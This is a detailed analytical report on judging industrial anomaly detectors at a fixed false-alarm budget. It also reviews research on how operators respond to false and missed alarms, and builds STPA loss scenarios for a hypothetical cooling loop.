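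Plants tend towards the second pattern. Water temperature changes little in 30 seconds, so a false reading that looks normal will usually still look normal half a minute later. The software can add to the problem by scoring overlapping stretches of data. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026), a set of slides from April, describes detectors that score 25-minute windows, with consecutive windows sharing about 96% of their data. Fifty simulated attacks of an hour each produce about 3,500 windows. Blakely estimates that counting the windows separately overstates the evidence sevenfold, and so counts the 50 attacks instead.

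Dependence between samples can also raise the false-positive rate. Hotelling's T² is a statistic that combines several readings into one measure of how unusual they are. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) simulates a T² alarm designed to give one false alarm every 370 samples on average. False alarms are more frequent when each sample resembles the previous one. Winkel and Zhang (2004), in *Serial Correlation of QC Data on the Use of Proper Control Charts*, warn that such dependence may also reduce the number of true alarms on traditional charts.

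*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines a similar problem in software testing: how much confidence an engineer should have in a program after 100,000 tests without a failure. Assuming that the tests are independent can be cautious at first, but it becomes too optimistic as successes accumulate. By analogy, an operator should not conclude from years of silence that a detector would catch an attack, because those years may contain thousands of repetitions of the same easy case.

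A sounder method is to apply the formula once to a whole event. The detection rate is then the share of attacks that raise at least one alert in time for the operator to act, and the false-positive rate is the share of equally long normal periods with at least one alert. In the cooling loop, the alert has to come within the first six minutes, or 12 scores, to leave the operator time to walk to the gauge. A per-sample false-positive rate of 0.1% would give at least one false alert in about 1.2% of six-minute periods if false alerts were independent, and in fewer if they cluster.

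Published tests rarely supply these figures. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of datasets for testing industrial detectors, reports that most evaluations label each record separately as normal or attack, and few score by event. The usual method does not measure delay and can penalise a detector for an early warning.

### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a real plant

The best available figures for $D$ at a stated budget come from Blakely's October 2026 study. It covers the widely used Tennessee Eastman simulation of a chemical plant, which has 53 data channels, and a real test loop with 143 channels that carries heat in liquid sodium, as some reactor designs do.

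The 11 detectors belong to four families. The classical family consists of Hotelling's T², two other statistical methods and a change-point detector, which looks for sudden shifts in the readings. The neural family consists of an autoencoder, which compresses the readings and tries to reconstruct them, and a forecaster, which predicts the next ones. Two detectors monitor the relationships between sensors, and three try to identify which readings cause changes in others.

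Blakely added nine kinds of disturbance to copies of normal recordings instead of attacking either plant. Each was derived from a control flaw that an STPA of the real facility had identified, though the simulator lacks the equipment for two of them. The study is a rare published link between STPA and learned detectors, but it uses STPA to choose what to test and does not analyse the operator who reads the alerts.

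Each disturbance has four severity tiers. The main results use the second tier, which often moves readings far from their usual values but keeps them within each channel's allowed range, so a fixed-limit alarm does not trip. The table gives the detection rate of the best detector in each family at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Disturbance | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator |
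|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature readings move together | 1.00 | 0.12 | – | – |
| False oscillation in the flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Control loop becomes unstable | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Linked readings shift consistently | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Readings break expected physical relationships | 1.00 | 0.10 | – | – |
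| Sensors lose precision and gain noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Earlier readings replace live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 0.12 in the worked example is the best result either neural detector achieved on the real plant. On the simulator, the neural family reached 0.90 and 1.00 on two disturbances, so an analyst who took $D$ from simulator results could badly overstate how much an operator can conclude from silence. The classical family generally kept much more of its simulator performance on the plant, but on false flow oscillations it fell from 1.00 to 0.06.

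The classical figures also overstate how well any single product would perform, because each figure comes from whichever of the four detectors did best on that disturbance. For example, the change-point detector performed no better than chance on the plant when linked readings shifted consistently, because it measures how fast readings change and a steady error does not affect that rate. A site that installed only this detector would need a separate check on the level of the readings. The analyst should ask a supplier for the exact detector's results on each type of disturbance.

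None of the families detected replayed readings on either process, because replayed readings are genuine earlier ones and look normal to the detector. If an operator puts the probability of replay at 1%, silence from the detector therefore leaves it at 1%. The operator believes that the dashboard shows the plant's current state, and the missing safeguard is a sign of that state that arrives through a separate channel.

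An average detection rate would hide this. Suppose the 1% prior is split evenly between a slow drift that the detector always flags and a replay that it never flags. Silence halves the probability of an attack to about 0.5%, all of it from replay. The silence should therefore reassure the operator only about the drift. The analyst should run the formula separately for each disturbance in the loss scenarios.

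Simulator results were somewhat better at predicting which detectors would do relatively well. At the 0.1% budget, about 22% of detector pairs changed order between the two processes. Blakely reports a positive association but does not call it statistically significant, because the significance depends on how the results are combined. A site could reasonably use a simulator to shorten its list of candidate detectors, but would still have to measure $D$ on its own plant.

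The study's rates are per sample, so a detector with a rate of 0.12 may notice far more than 12% of attacks if each attack eventually produces one flagged sample. The plant was in steady operation in 96.4% of the labelled segments of the record, with no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects that learned models might overtake the classical ones in a plant that changes state often. An analyst could therefore learn little from these figures about the cooling loop in the hour after a restart.

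Also, nobody adjusted the disturbances in response to the detectors, as a capable attacker might, and doing so could lower the detection rates. For commands to valves and pumps, the altered recordings do not show how the controllers would have reacted, and it is unclear whether that makes detection easier or harder. Finally, the thresholds came from the detectors' training data. Given what Shi and colleagues found on SWaT, the false-positive rate in service could be well above 0.1%.

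### Why the 2025 results look different

An earlier study from the same group appears to contradict one of these results. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four detectors on altered recordings from METL, a sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory. The hardest disturbance to detect was "precision trust decay", in which sensors gradually lose precision and gain noise. In the 2026 study, however, the best classical detector flagged every sample of this disturbance.

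The 2025 figure for precision trust decay, 0.592, is an AUC (area under the curve), not a detection rate. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, and guessing gives 0.5. It averages over every possible threshold, including many that would be unacceptable in a control room, whereas the 2026 rates apply at one strict threshold.

The two measures can differ widely for replay attacks. Their average AUC in 2025 was 0.643, so an attack sample outscored a normal one in about 64 of 100 pairs. To raise an alert at a 0.1% budget, a sample has to outscore about 999 in every 1,000 normal ones. A detector could reach that AUC without any attack sample scoring high enough to raise an alert, which would be consistent with the complete miss in 2026.

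The studies also summarise their detectors differently. The 0.592 is an average over four detectors, including one that did worse than chance. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025), the longer laboratory report, explains that the loss of precision made false readings look steadier than real ones, so the change-point detector gave higher scores to normal data. The forecaster did best on this disturbance, with 0.689. In the 2026 study, the neural family, which also includes a forecaster, flagged none of it on the plant, while the best classical detector and the best detector of relationships between sensors both reached 1.00.

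Three of the four classical detectors in the 2026 study were not in the 2025 one. The change-point detector was in both, but it combined sensors differently. In 2025 it used the highest score from any single sensor, so one sensor that naturally fluctuates a lot could mask the others. In 2026 it averaged the 30 highest scores. The group also redesigned the disturbances, which ranged from 1% to 100% of a preset size in 2025 and were sized from each channel's range in 2026. No experiment changed these things one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

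The size of the 2025 experiment is uncertain. The conference paper reports 15 types of attack and 300 runs, while the laboratory report gives 12 types and 243 runs, yet each detector's average is the same in both.

The arithmetic above gives reason to doubt the conference paper's suggestion that an AUC between 0.75 and 0.85 is good enough to support automated responses. An AUC does not determine a false-positive rate, so nobody can use it to calculate how many false alarms would reach the control room in a day, or how often an automatic shutdown would stop a healthy generator.

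## Finding out how operators respond to unreliable alarms

The probability formulas show what an operator should conclude from an alert or a silence, but they do not predict what the operator will do. An operator may know that half the alerts are genuine and still ignore them because other work is more pressing. A loss scenario in which "the operator dismisses the alert" includes a claim about behaviour, so the analyst needs to know how strong the evidence for it is. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, with some from interviews with practitioners and an account of a detector in daily use at an electricity company.

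### Answering alarms that are often false

Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance from reliance in work published in 2001 and 2004. According to his analysis, compliance should depend on the probability that something is wrong when the system gives an alert, and reliance should depend on the probability that nothing is wrong when the system is silent. If people behaved this way, false alarms would weaken only compliance, and misses would weaken only reliance.

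Compliance is fairly easy to measure, because an experimenter can count how many alarms people answer. Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, did this with 56 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Participants ordered chemicals in one part of the screen while containers of finished product arrived in another, at 7.5 a minute. A red light meant that a container was probably faulty. The participant could click "repair" or carry on ordering, but could not inspect the container. The five groups had alarms whose warnings were genuine 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Participants learned how reliable their alarm was by practising on 100 containers, with a sound after each wrong decision.

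When 70% or 90% of the alarms were genuine, participants answered more than 90% of them. When 50% or fewer were genuine, they answered roughly the share they believed to be genuine. Their beliefs were fairly accurate, although they overrated the worst alarm and underrated the two best.

Wiczorek and Manzey interpret this as a rational choice to spend time where it earns the most points. The scoring gives some reason to doubt that. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two. If 30% of alarms are genuine, a participant who never clicks "repair" is right 70% of the time. A participant who repairs 30% of the containers, with no way to tell which ones are faulty, is right only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of the time, and also has less time for ordering. Psychologists call this habit of responding at the same rate as genuine alarms occur probability matching.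 An operator whose alarm log shows responses to a third of the alerts may therefore not know which alerts need a response.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews several earlier experiments that found much the same. Researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, and people complied at about those rates. People who could check an alarm checked more often when they knew it was unreliable, which slowed their response. People who could not check tended to answer every alarm or none. The operator of the invented cooling loop falls between these two groups, since checking the gauge is possible but takes four minutes.

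This loss of response after false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect, a name Wiczorek and Manzey trace to Breznitz's 1983 book on the psychology of false alarms. Operators may respond less often or more slowly. With ten minutes before the generator overheats, a slow response could be as harmful as none.

### Relying on an alarm that stays quiet

Reliance is harder to observe because it consists of doing nothing. Researchers therefore look at where people direct their attention while no alarm is sounding, or at how well they do their other work.

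In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of people flying a simulated drone. Participants had to complete a mission, search the ground and watch the aircraft's gauges for faults. One group had no automatic monitor and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had monitors that were right 60% of the time, one that raised false alerts and one that missed faults. According to the compliance-reliance model, people whose monitor misses faults should look at the gauges more while it is quiet, and people whose monitor raises false alerts should respond less readily when it sounds. The scanning results were consistent with the model. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two more drone experiments to separate the effects of false alarms and misses when people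 are busy.

In *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009), Stephen Rice tested whether a single attitude could explain both why people dismiss alerts and why they trust an alarm's silence. Participants looked for enemy targets in aerial photographs after an automatic aid had given its recommendation. Rice varied how reliable the aid was and which kind of error it tended to make. Explaining the results required at least two processes, rather than one general level of trust that rises or falls with every error. This supports keeping dismissed alerts and trusted silences as separate causes in a hazard analysis.

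In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked whether false alarms do more harm than misses. They found that misses reduced only reliance, whereas false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and published their results in a journal the following year. Rice and McCarley reported the same pattern in 2011. False alarms may have the broader effect because people notice them more readily than misses and conclude that the whole device is poor.

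An operator can therefore ignore a detector's alerts and still assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent, but these results suggest that this combination is less common than it would be if the two responses were independent. An operator who has stopped responding to the alerts may also have gone back to watching the dashboard.

The same asymmetry complicates tuning a detector. Raising the threshold to cut false alerts makes the detector's silence weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. But if false alarms had been holding reliance down, removing them could make operators rely on that silence more. This is an inference from the results, since none of these experiments changed a threshold partway through. It is still a good reason to consider the effect on reliance before recording "fewer false alerts" as an improvement.

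### Asking people how much they trust the alarm

A questionnaire on how much operators trust the detector could mislead a plant about how they respond to alarms, even if it saves effort. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants trusted the alarms least when half were genuine, and trust rose towards both extremes. People whose alarms were 90% false expressed more trust than people whose alarms were 50% false, yet answered far fewer. Participants may have been rating how predictable the alarm was. Their estimates of how often it was right correlated at 0.65 with their responses, compared with 0.35 for their trust ratings, and trust did not explain the link between estimates and responses.

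Other researchers give trust a larger role. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a doctoral dissertation, argues that false alarms reduce compliance by reducing trust. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment in which 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft at high or low risk, proposes that trust has this role only when people face a clear choice and depending on the alarm carries some risk. Losing two points on a container is a small risk, so both accounts could be correct. Asking operators how often they think the alerts are right, and recording what they do when one arrives, is safer for the analyst.

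### Fifty per cent or 86% false intrusion alerts

The 2023 experiment is closer to security work. The researchers recruited 52 people from computing courses, mailing lists and the security office at a university in North Carolina. Participants played junior analysts and decided whether to escalate each alert to a senior colleague. The alerts were about "impossible travel", in which one user logs in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them. A playbook gave typical travel times and levels of concern for each city. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right. The experiment's "false alarm rate" is the share of alerts that are false, not the false-positive rate.

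One group saw 25 genuine alerts and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 genuine alerts and 43 false ones (86% false). After dropping one participant who failed an attention check, the researchers compared groups of 25 and 26 people.

| Median result | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of genuine alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were genuine | 80% | 33% |
| Minutes to judge all the alerts | 13.4 | 18.8 |

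The second and third rows differ significantly between the groups. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* takes the second row as a sign that a lower proportion of false alerts makes analysts more accurate. Most of that difference, however, would appear even if both groups behaved identically, because a larger share of the second group's alerts were false. If everyone escalated 78% of genuine alerts and 25% of false ones, the first group would escalate 19.5 genuine and 6.25 false alerts, so 76% of its escalations would be genuine. The second group would escalate 5.5 genuine and 10.75 false alerts, so 34% would be genuine. These figures are close to the observed ones. Average overall accuracy was also nearly the same in both groups, at 75% and 76%.

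The extra time could have a similar explanation. If a false alert takes about 24 seconds to judge and a genuine one about eight, the average would be 16 seconds in the first group and about 22 in the second. The measured averages were 15.6 and 21.4 seconds. The researchers say that comparing decision times for genuine and false alerts would need more analysis. Whatever the cause, the second group's senior colleagues would receive far more false escalations, which would mean extra work.

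The first row does not show that many false alerts are harmless. Each person in the second group saw only seven genuine alerts, so missing one lowered that person's score by 14 percentage points. The group means, as opposed to the medians, were 78% and 69%. This difference was not statistically significant, but a real decline could easily go undetected in a study of this size.

The cooling-loop operator could also face a much worse mix of alerts. When attacks are rare, nearly 99% of alerts may have nothing to do with an attack. The 2023 paper cites Sawyer and Hancock's study of phishing emails, which found that people caught fewer attacks when only about 1% of the messages were malicious.

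Participants had to open and judge every alert, so the experiment cannot show how often a busy operator would leave one unread. They also never had to interpret the absence of an alert, so the experiment provides no evidence about reliance.

### Simulated plants

*A study on trust in alarms in a nuclear power plant (2015)* used a microworld, a simplified process that a student can learn to run in a short session. Undergraduates diagnosed two faults of different complexity. The researchers measured trust, compliance and diagnosis with two-state alarms, which are either on or off, and with three-state alarms. Participants performed better with the three-state alarms and trusted them more.

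A learned detector could produce a third state from its score. In the steel-mill example, a score of 13 could trigger a caution if the lower threshold were 12 and the full alarm began at 15. The microworld result makes this idea worth testing. A middle state gives the operator more information about doubtful readings, but the extra trust in the display would be a disadvantage when readings are replayed, because they raise no alert at any level.

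The largest simulator study here is Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with some staff, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87, in four groups:

- 22 people had plain alarms and paper procedures.
- 23 people had alarms ranked by priority and paper procedures.
- 21 people had ranked alarms and procedures on the screen.
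- 21 people had all of that and an AI support system, which detected the fault early, warned of its consequences and listed the steps to recover.

Every participant handled three faults. In the first, a pressure controller failed, and in the second, a nitrogen supply failed. In the third, cooling failed and a flood of alarms followed. Participants then had to keep the reactor running safely for 18 minutes until a field operator could repair the cooling.

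In the first two faults, people with AI support reacted and recovered faster, and triggered fewer alarms, than people who had the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI support. These differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. But the share of people who failed outright did not differ significantly between the groups in any of the three faults. In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that people with AI support acknowledged more alarms. Clicking to acknowledge an alarm does not fix anything. Amazu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the system in complex situations.

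Ranking the alarms may have helped more in the flood, when it mattered most. There, people with ranked alarms and paper procedures failed less often than people with plain alarms. But the study compared these two groups on 31 results, and one or two of those would probably appear significant by chance. The finding needs to be replicated before an analyst bases a requirement on it.

Participants' opinions did not match their performance. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), which covers the same 92 people, reports that the group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedural support slightly higher than the other groups, including the one with AI support, rated theirs.

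For a hazard analysis, the study's main limitation is that it had no condition in which the AI support was less reliable. It can show that good advice speeds up a student's response to a simple fault, but not how people respond when the advice is repeatedly wrong. The support also combined early detection with recovery instructions, so the results don't show which of them saved the time. That matters here because a learned detector normally provides only detection.

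### Alerts at work

Learned detectors are still uncommon in industrial control. To find out why, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025, *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect these systems. Their earlier poster, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2024), describes how interviewees, including engineers, vendors and consultants, work with alarms. They set up detection before an incident, diagnose the alarm and respond during it, and adjust the alarm system afterwards.

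The interviewees often struggled with work beyond detection, especially diagnosis. An operator may believe an alert completely and still do nothing useful, because "abnormal reading" does not identify which pump to check. Experiments on false alarms tend to leave out this cause, so the interviews give the analyst something to add. Fung and colleagues also found that low trust in vendors' technology and limited data collection were among the barriers to adopting AI. That finding concerns whether a plant adopts such a tool, so it is weak evidence that operators dismiss alerts from a detector they already have.

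For *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime*, Steidl, Dornauer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people at 12 companies, most of which make or run software. Five interviewees, from four companies, used the same commercial AI monitoring tool, and all five complained about false positives. Three of them, from two companies, received an email whenever the tool suspected a problem, and said the false alerts had led them to ignore the emails.

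This is the most direct account here of people giving up on a learned detector's alerts. But it comes from offices, where an email is easy to ignore and the usual consequence is a slow or broken service. A message on a control-room alarm list is harder to ignore, and other people in the room may see it. Steidl and colleagues chose companies from their own contacts, so "three of five" is not an estimate of how common the habit is.

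Another interviewee found it hard to tell whether a program was quiet or its logging had failed, because some parts of the company's software could go for a time without writing any log messages. The company had the system record a regular "heartbeat" to show that logging still worked. The time of the detector's latest score serves the same purpose in the cooling loop.

Interviews are generally much better at revealing false alerts than missed events, because practitioners seldom learn of a miss. An analyst who counts complaints could easily mistake false alerts, the more visible problem, for the main one.

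Sometimes the person who should read an alert never does. Nunes, Kayan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting user-centred design to secure industrial control systems*, questioned a panel of three industrial-security specialists from different organisations, who said that safety engineers tend not to look at intrusion-detection alerts and that network alerts are completely separate from safety alerts. In their experience, a report of an attack usually starts with the operations team, passes through specialist engineers and security analysts, and may reach the board. They said that decisions about an imminent safety problem take hours.

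Three experts are too few to establish how most plants work, and the panel warned that the reporting chain might differ between sectors. But their account gives the analyst a reason to ask on site how long a decision takes to go through the chain. If it normally takes hours and the generator overheats in ten minutes, the operator needs permission to shut the generator down without waiting. The panel also wanted each alert to include a confidence rating and an explanation of how the system produced it, which is a question for the display's design.

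### A detector in daily use

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Vautier, Caron and colleagues, 2026) describes TAMIS, a learned detector run by the French electricity producer EDF. TAMIS compares next-day operating forecasts for power plants and reservoirs, each consisting of 48 half-hourly values, with about three years of history. The most unusual cases go into a daily newsletter for energy experts, who decide which ones to investigate.

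Before TAMIS, the main difficulty was the number of alarms. Experts reported that the ranked newsletter let them concentrate on the most serious deviations. They also found that the features behind a score, such as the day's highest value or the number of missing values, helped them identify physical causes quickly. Most of the remaining false positives occurred when the data differed from the model's training data.

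Vautier and colleagues say that TAMIS significantly reduced alert fatigue, but they do not report how many alerts experts read, investigated or dismissed before and after the change, so the claim rests on what experts said. It could well be true, since a shorter list is easier to work through. The experts' job also differs from a control-room operator's. They review the next day's plan and can take a morning to look into a strange forecast, while the cooling-loop operator has only minutes.

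Ranking can also hide anomalies, because a forecast that ranks just below the cut does not appear in the newsletter and a reader may assume that nothing was wrong with it. EDF's experts confirm or reject alerts, and engineers use their decisions to retrain the model, which should gradually reduce false alerts. Retraining is less likely to help the model catch anomalies that ranked too low for anyone to review, unless someone also examines a sample of the omitted forecasts.

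### What changes between a laboratory and a control room

Students and paid volunteers took part in most of these experiments. An experienced operator knows the plant better, has more to lose from a mistake, and may have years of habits that a student lacks. It is hard to predict how these differences would affect responses to alarms. Experience could help the operator recognise a genuine alert, but it could also lead them to dismiss one as another sensor fault.

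The frequency of events differs even more. In Wiczorek and Manzey's least reliable condition, participants saw about 41 alarms in 13 minutes, and a faulty container arrived roughly every three minutes. At three false alarms a day, the cooling-loop operator would take about two weeks to see as many alarms, and might not see an attack in an entire career.

This especially affects the evidence on misses. People in the experiments came to rely less on an alarm that missed things because they could discover the misses. Wiczorek and Manzey even played a sound after each mistake during practice. A control room has no such sound, so the measured drop in reliance doesn't show that operators will become suitably cautious by themselves.

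Finally, none of the experiments included an attacker who altered the information that people used for checking. The drone's gauges and the playbook for the intrusion alerts were both accurate. However, Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that a group targeting US water and energy sites since at least March 2026 has manipulated data on operators' displays. A suspicious participant who checks the gauges in an experiment usually gets closer to the truth, but an equally careful operator could check a falsified dashboard during an attack and become more confident that nothing is wrong.

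### Labelling an assumption

The analyst can deal with these differences by labelling every claim about behaviour in a loss scenario. The claim should first describe something that an observer could see. "Operator does not open the message within two minutes" will do, but "operator distrusts the detector" will not, because two people could watch the same shift and disagree about it. The following rule is a proposal for this purpose and does not come from STPA-Sec:

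- Measured: someone recorded people doing it. The label must say who the people were and how often alerts arrived.
- Reported: practitioners said that they or their colleagues do it, but nobody recorded it.
- Assumed: neither applies, or the claim goes beyond what the study recorded.

A claim often has to be split before its parts can be labelled as measured or assumed. For example, experiments with volunteers have measured that people answer fewer alarms when more of them are false. That an operator at this station answers 30% of them is an assumption about the size of the effect. Applying the volunteers' result to experienced operators is also an assumption, though a fairly safe one given how many experiments agree.

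| Claim about the cooling-loop operator | Label | Basis and what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Answers fewer alerts when most have been false | Measured, direction only | Wiczorek and Manzey: volunteers, about three or more alarms a minute |
| Watches the dashboard less while a reliable detector is silent | Measured, direction only | Wickens and colleagues: simulated drone flights, honest gauges |
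| Stops opening the detector's messages | Reported | Steidl and colleagues: three people, emails about software |
| Believes an alert but cannot tell what is wrong | Reported | Fung and colleagues: practitioners' difficulties with diagnosis |
| Walks to the gauge after every alert | Assumed | No study of operators with a four-minute check |
| Doubts the dashboard when it contradicts the detector | Assumed | No experiment with falsified readings |

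A scenario in which the operator fails can stay in the analysis with the label "assumed", because analysts use STPA to find how a loss could happen, and an operator could plausibly dismiss an alert whether or not anyone has measured it. A safeguard that depends on the operator doing the right thing should be supported by a measurement, preferably from the station's own staff. If the analyst wrongly assumes that operators will ignore an alert, the station may buy an indicator it did not need, but if the analyst wrongly assumes that they will walk to the gauge, the generator may overheat.

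## Writing scenarios in which operators trust a silent detector

An operator who assumes all is well because a detector is silent is often reasoning sensibly from wrong information. The loss scenario should therefore explain how the information came to be wrong and what could have corrected it. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) sets out the chain of causes for a crash like that of the Mars Polar Lander. A scenario about an operator can follow the same order, from physical cause to misleading feedback, false belief, unsafe control action and loss.

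### From lost flow to an overheated generator

Suppose an intruder slows the cooling-loop pump until the flow almost stops, so that the generator will overheat in ten minutes. Meanwhile, the four readings on the network repeat values from an earlier, normal hour, and both the dashboard and the detector use those readings.

| Minutes since flow was lost | What happens | Operator's false belief | Feedback that sustains it | Missing safeguard |
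|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Real flow almost stops | "Water is flowing normally" | Dashboard shows 100 litres a second | A flow indication that reaches the control room without using the network |
| 0.5 | Detector scores the old readings and raises no alert | "It would catch any loss of flow" | Empty alarm list | Training on which attacks the detector cannot reveal |
| 4 | A maintenance worker phones to say that the generator hall is hot | "Something else is heating the hall" | Dashboard shows normal water temperatures | A rule that such a report calls for a check outside the network |
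| 6 | Last moment to leave for the gauge and be back in time | "There is nothing to check" | Twelve scores without an alert | An automatic shutdown triggered by the generator's own temperature |

The operator has not shut the generator down by minute ten, which is the first unsafe control action in the cooling-loop table. The shutdown is mistimed instead if the worker phones at minute seven and the operator walks to the gauge, learns the truth, and gets back at minute eleven. The rule about outside reports would work better if it required the operator to ask the caller to read the gauge.

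Regular walks to the gauge would take too much time to be a practical safeguard. The flow could stop just after a reading, so the operator would have to take the next one within eight minutes to leave two minutes for the walk back. A four-minute round trip every eight minutes would take up half the shift.

### Five causes of silence

For an alert to reach the operator, the detector must be running, cover the affected equipment and operating mode, have sound training data, and flag the readings as unusual, and the alert must then be delivered. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) recommends building scenarios from the top down instead of searching backwards, and going through these conditions in turn is one way to do that. The division into five causes of silence is inferred from how detectors work, and the time limits in the table are invented.

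| Cause of silence | What the operator wrongly believes | Constraint for the cooling loop |
|---|---|---|
| Attack resembles normal operation | "Normal readings mean that water is flowing" | The control room shall have a flow indication that does not use the plant network |
| Equipment or mode is not covered | "The detector works in every mode" | The display shall show "not monitored" in any mode in which engineers have not tested the detector |
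| Training data were corrupted | "The new version is at least as good as the old one" | Engineers shall test each new version on separately stored recordings of known faults before using it |
| Detector has stopped | "It is still scoring" | An alarm shall sound when the latest score is more than a minute old |
| Alert was not delivered | "I would have heard about any alert" | A weekly test alert shall appear on the operator's list within ten seconds |

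### Attacks that resemble normal operation

Replay attacks falsify readings, but a process can also move towards harm while its readings are true. Blakely's April slides describe disturbances that stay within the plant's physical limits, so each reading is acceptable by itself even though the total effect is significant. For example, a generator that runs slightly warm for months could wear out early without producing an abnormal reading. If engineers have raised the detector's alert threshold to reduce nuisance alerts, more of these disturbances will pass as normal.

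Newer models that come already trained on time series from many sources may not solve this. Some companies and laboratories offer them, and they would suit a plant with few good recordings of its own. *On the Application of Time-Series Foundation Models for Detecting Long-Context Anomalies* evaluated two such models on three industrial systems and found that they struggled with long-lasting anomalies, which are common in attacks on these systems.

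Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, distinguish between attacks that shut down operators' screens and attacks that put false data on them. A blank screen gives operators a clear reason to act, but false data may delay their response. They also point out that a mechanical device with no network connection, such as a pressure release valve, can limit the damage and is not vulnerable to a cyberattack. The flow indication in the first constraint has the same advantage if its wiring and display are also separate from the network.

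### Equipment and operating modes that the detector does not cover

A detector may miss a fault because the same readings are normal at other times. During a planned stop of the cooling loop, the pump is off, the flow is zero and the water temperatures change slowly. If the pump stops while the generator is running, the readings may look much the same at first, because the hot water stays in the generator and does not reach the next temperature sensor. A detector trained on data that includes planned stops could stay silent, because generator output, which would distinguish the two cases, is not one of its four inputs. The dashboard would correctly show zero flow, but an operator waiting for an alert might not look at it.

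Islam and Carden (2026) tested this kind of blind spot in *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, using an extended version of the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The simulated plant had three modes, which made two products in proportions of 50/50, 90/10 or 10/90. They trained one autoencoder on normal data from all three modes and a separate autoencoder for each mode. To represent an attack, they then changed the mode without signalling the change to the monitoring system.

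The separate autoencoders detected every change. The pooled autoencoder did worst when the plant moved from the 50/50 mode to the 10/90 mode, detecting the change in only two of nine runs. The paper's abstract reports that the pooled autoencoder failed in 77.8% of the scenarios, but in the results that figure (seven of nine) is for this transition.

The comparison favours the separate autoencoders because each was tied to the mode that was supposed to be running. The pooled model was not given the intended mode, so it had little basis for treating a different normal mode as wrong. The separate autoencoders' advantage on ordinary faults was modest, with an average AUC of 0.72 against 0.68. Islam and Carden also set the thresholds loosely, to flag about 5% of normal samples, which would mean 144 false alerts a day in the cooling loop.

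The experiment supports giving the cooling loop's detector the generator's operating state. The detector should get this information from a source that an intruder on the network cannot change, because a false "planned stop" could bring the blind spot back.

If the training data contains no recordings of an operating mode, such as start-up, the detector is more likely to raise false alarms in that mode, because the readings will differ from those it was trained on. Engineers may then switch it off during start-ups to avoid the alerts. Unless the display shows that the detector is off, the operator will take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

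### Training data that contain an attack

Engineers usually train these detectors on recordings they believe to be normal. If the recordings contain an attack or an unnoticed fault, the detector may not raise an alarm when the same thing happens again, even if nobody tampered with the data. For example, a partial blockage that went unnoticed in the cooling loop for four days would make up about 1% of a year's recordings.

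In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 11 detectors on data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. They added attack samples to the normal training data, equal to 1% to 10% of its size, and then tested the detectors on clean data. They scored the detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attack samples flagged with the share of alerts that are genuine.

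With clean training data, a neural detector that reconstructs sequences of readings had the best F1, at 0.88. Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack samples to the training data cut its F1 to 0.44. Three detectors that compare each sample with its closest neighbours in the training data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. Each missed more than about 70% of attack samples in at least one setting tested. This is unsurprising, because an attack sample in the training data gives similar attacks a close neighbour.

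Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes the readings by a few main patterns, never lost more than 0.045. However, it missed 31% of attack samples even with clean training data, compared with 20% for the neural detector. A plant with carefully checked recordings might reasonably prefer the neural detector, while one that retrains automatically from its archive has more reason to choose PCA.

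These results come from one testbed. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues also split the recordings at random, so an added sample and a test sample could come from the same attack, moments apart. The losses may therefore be smaller for an attack unlike anything in the contaminated recordings.

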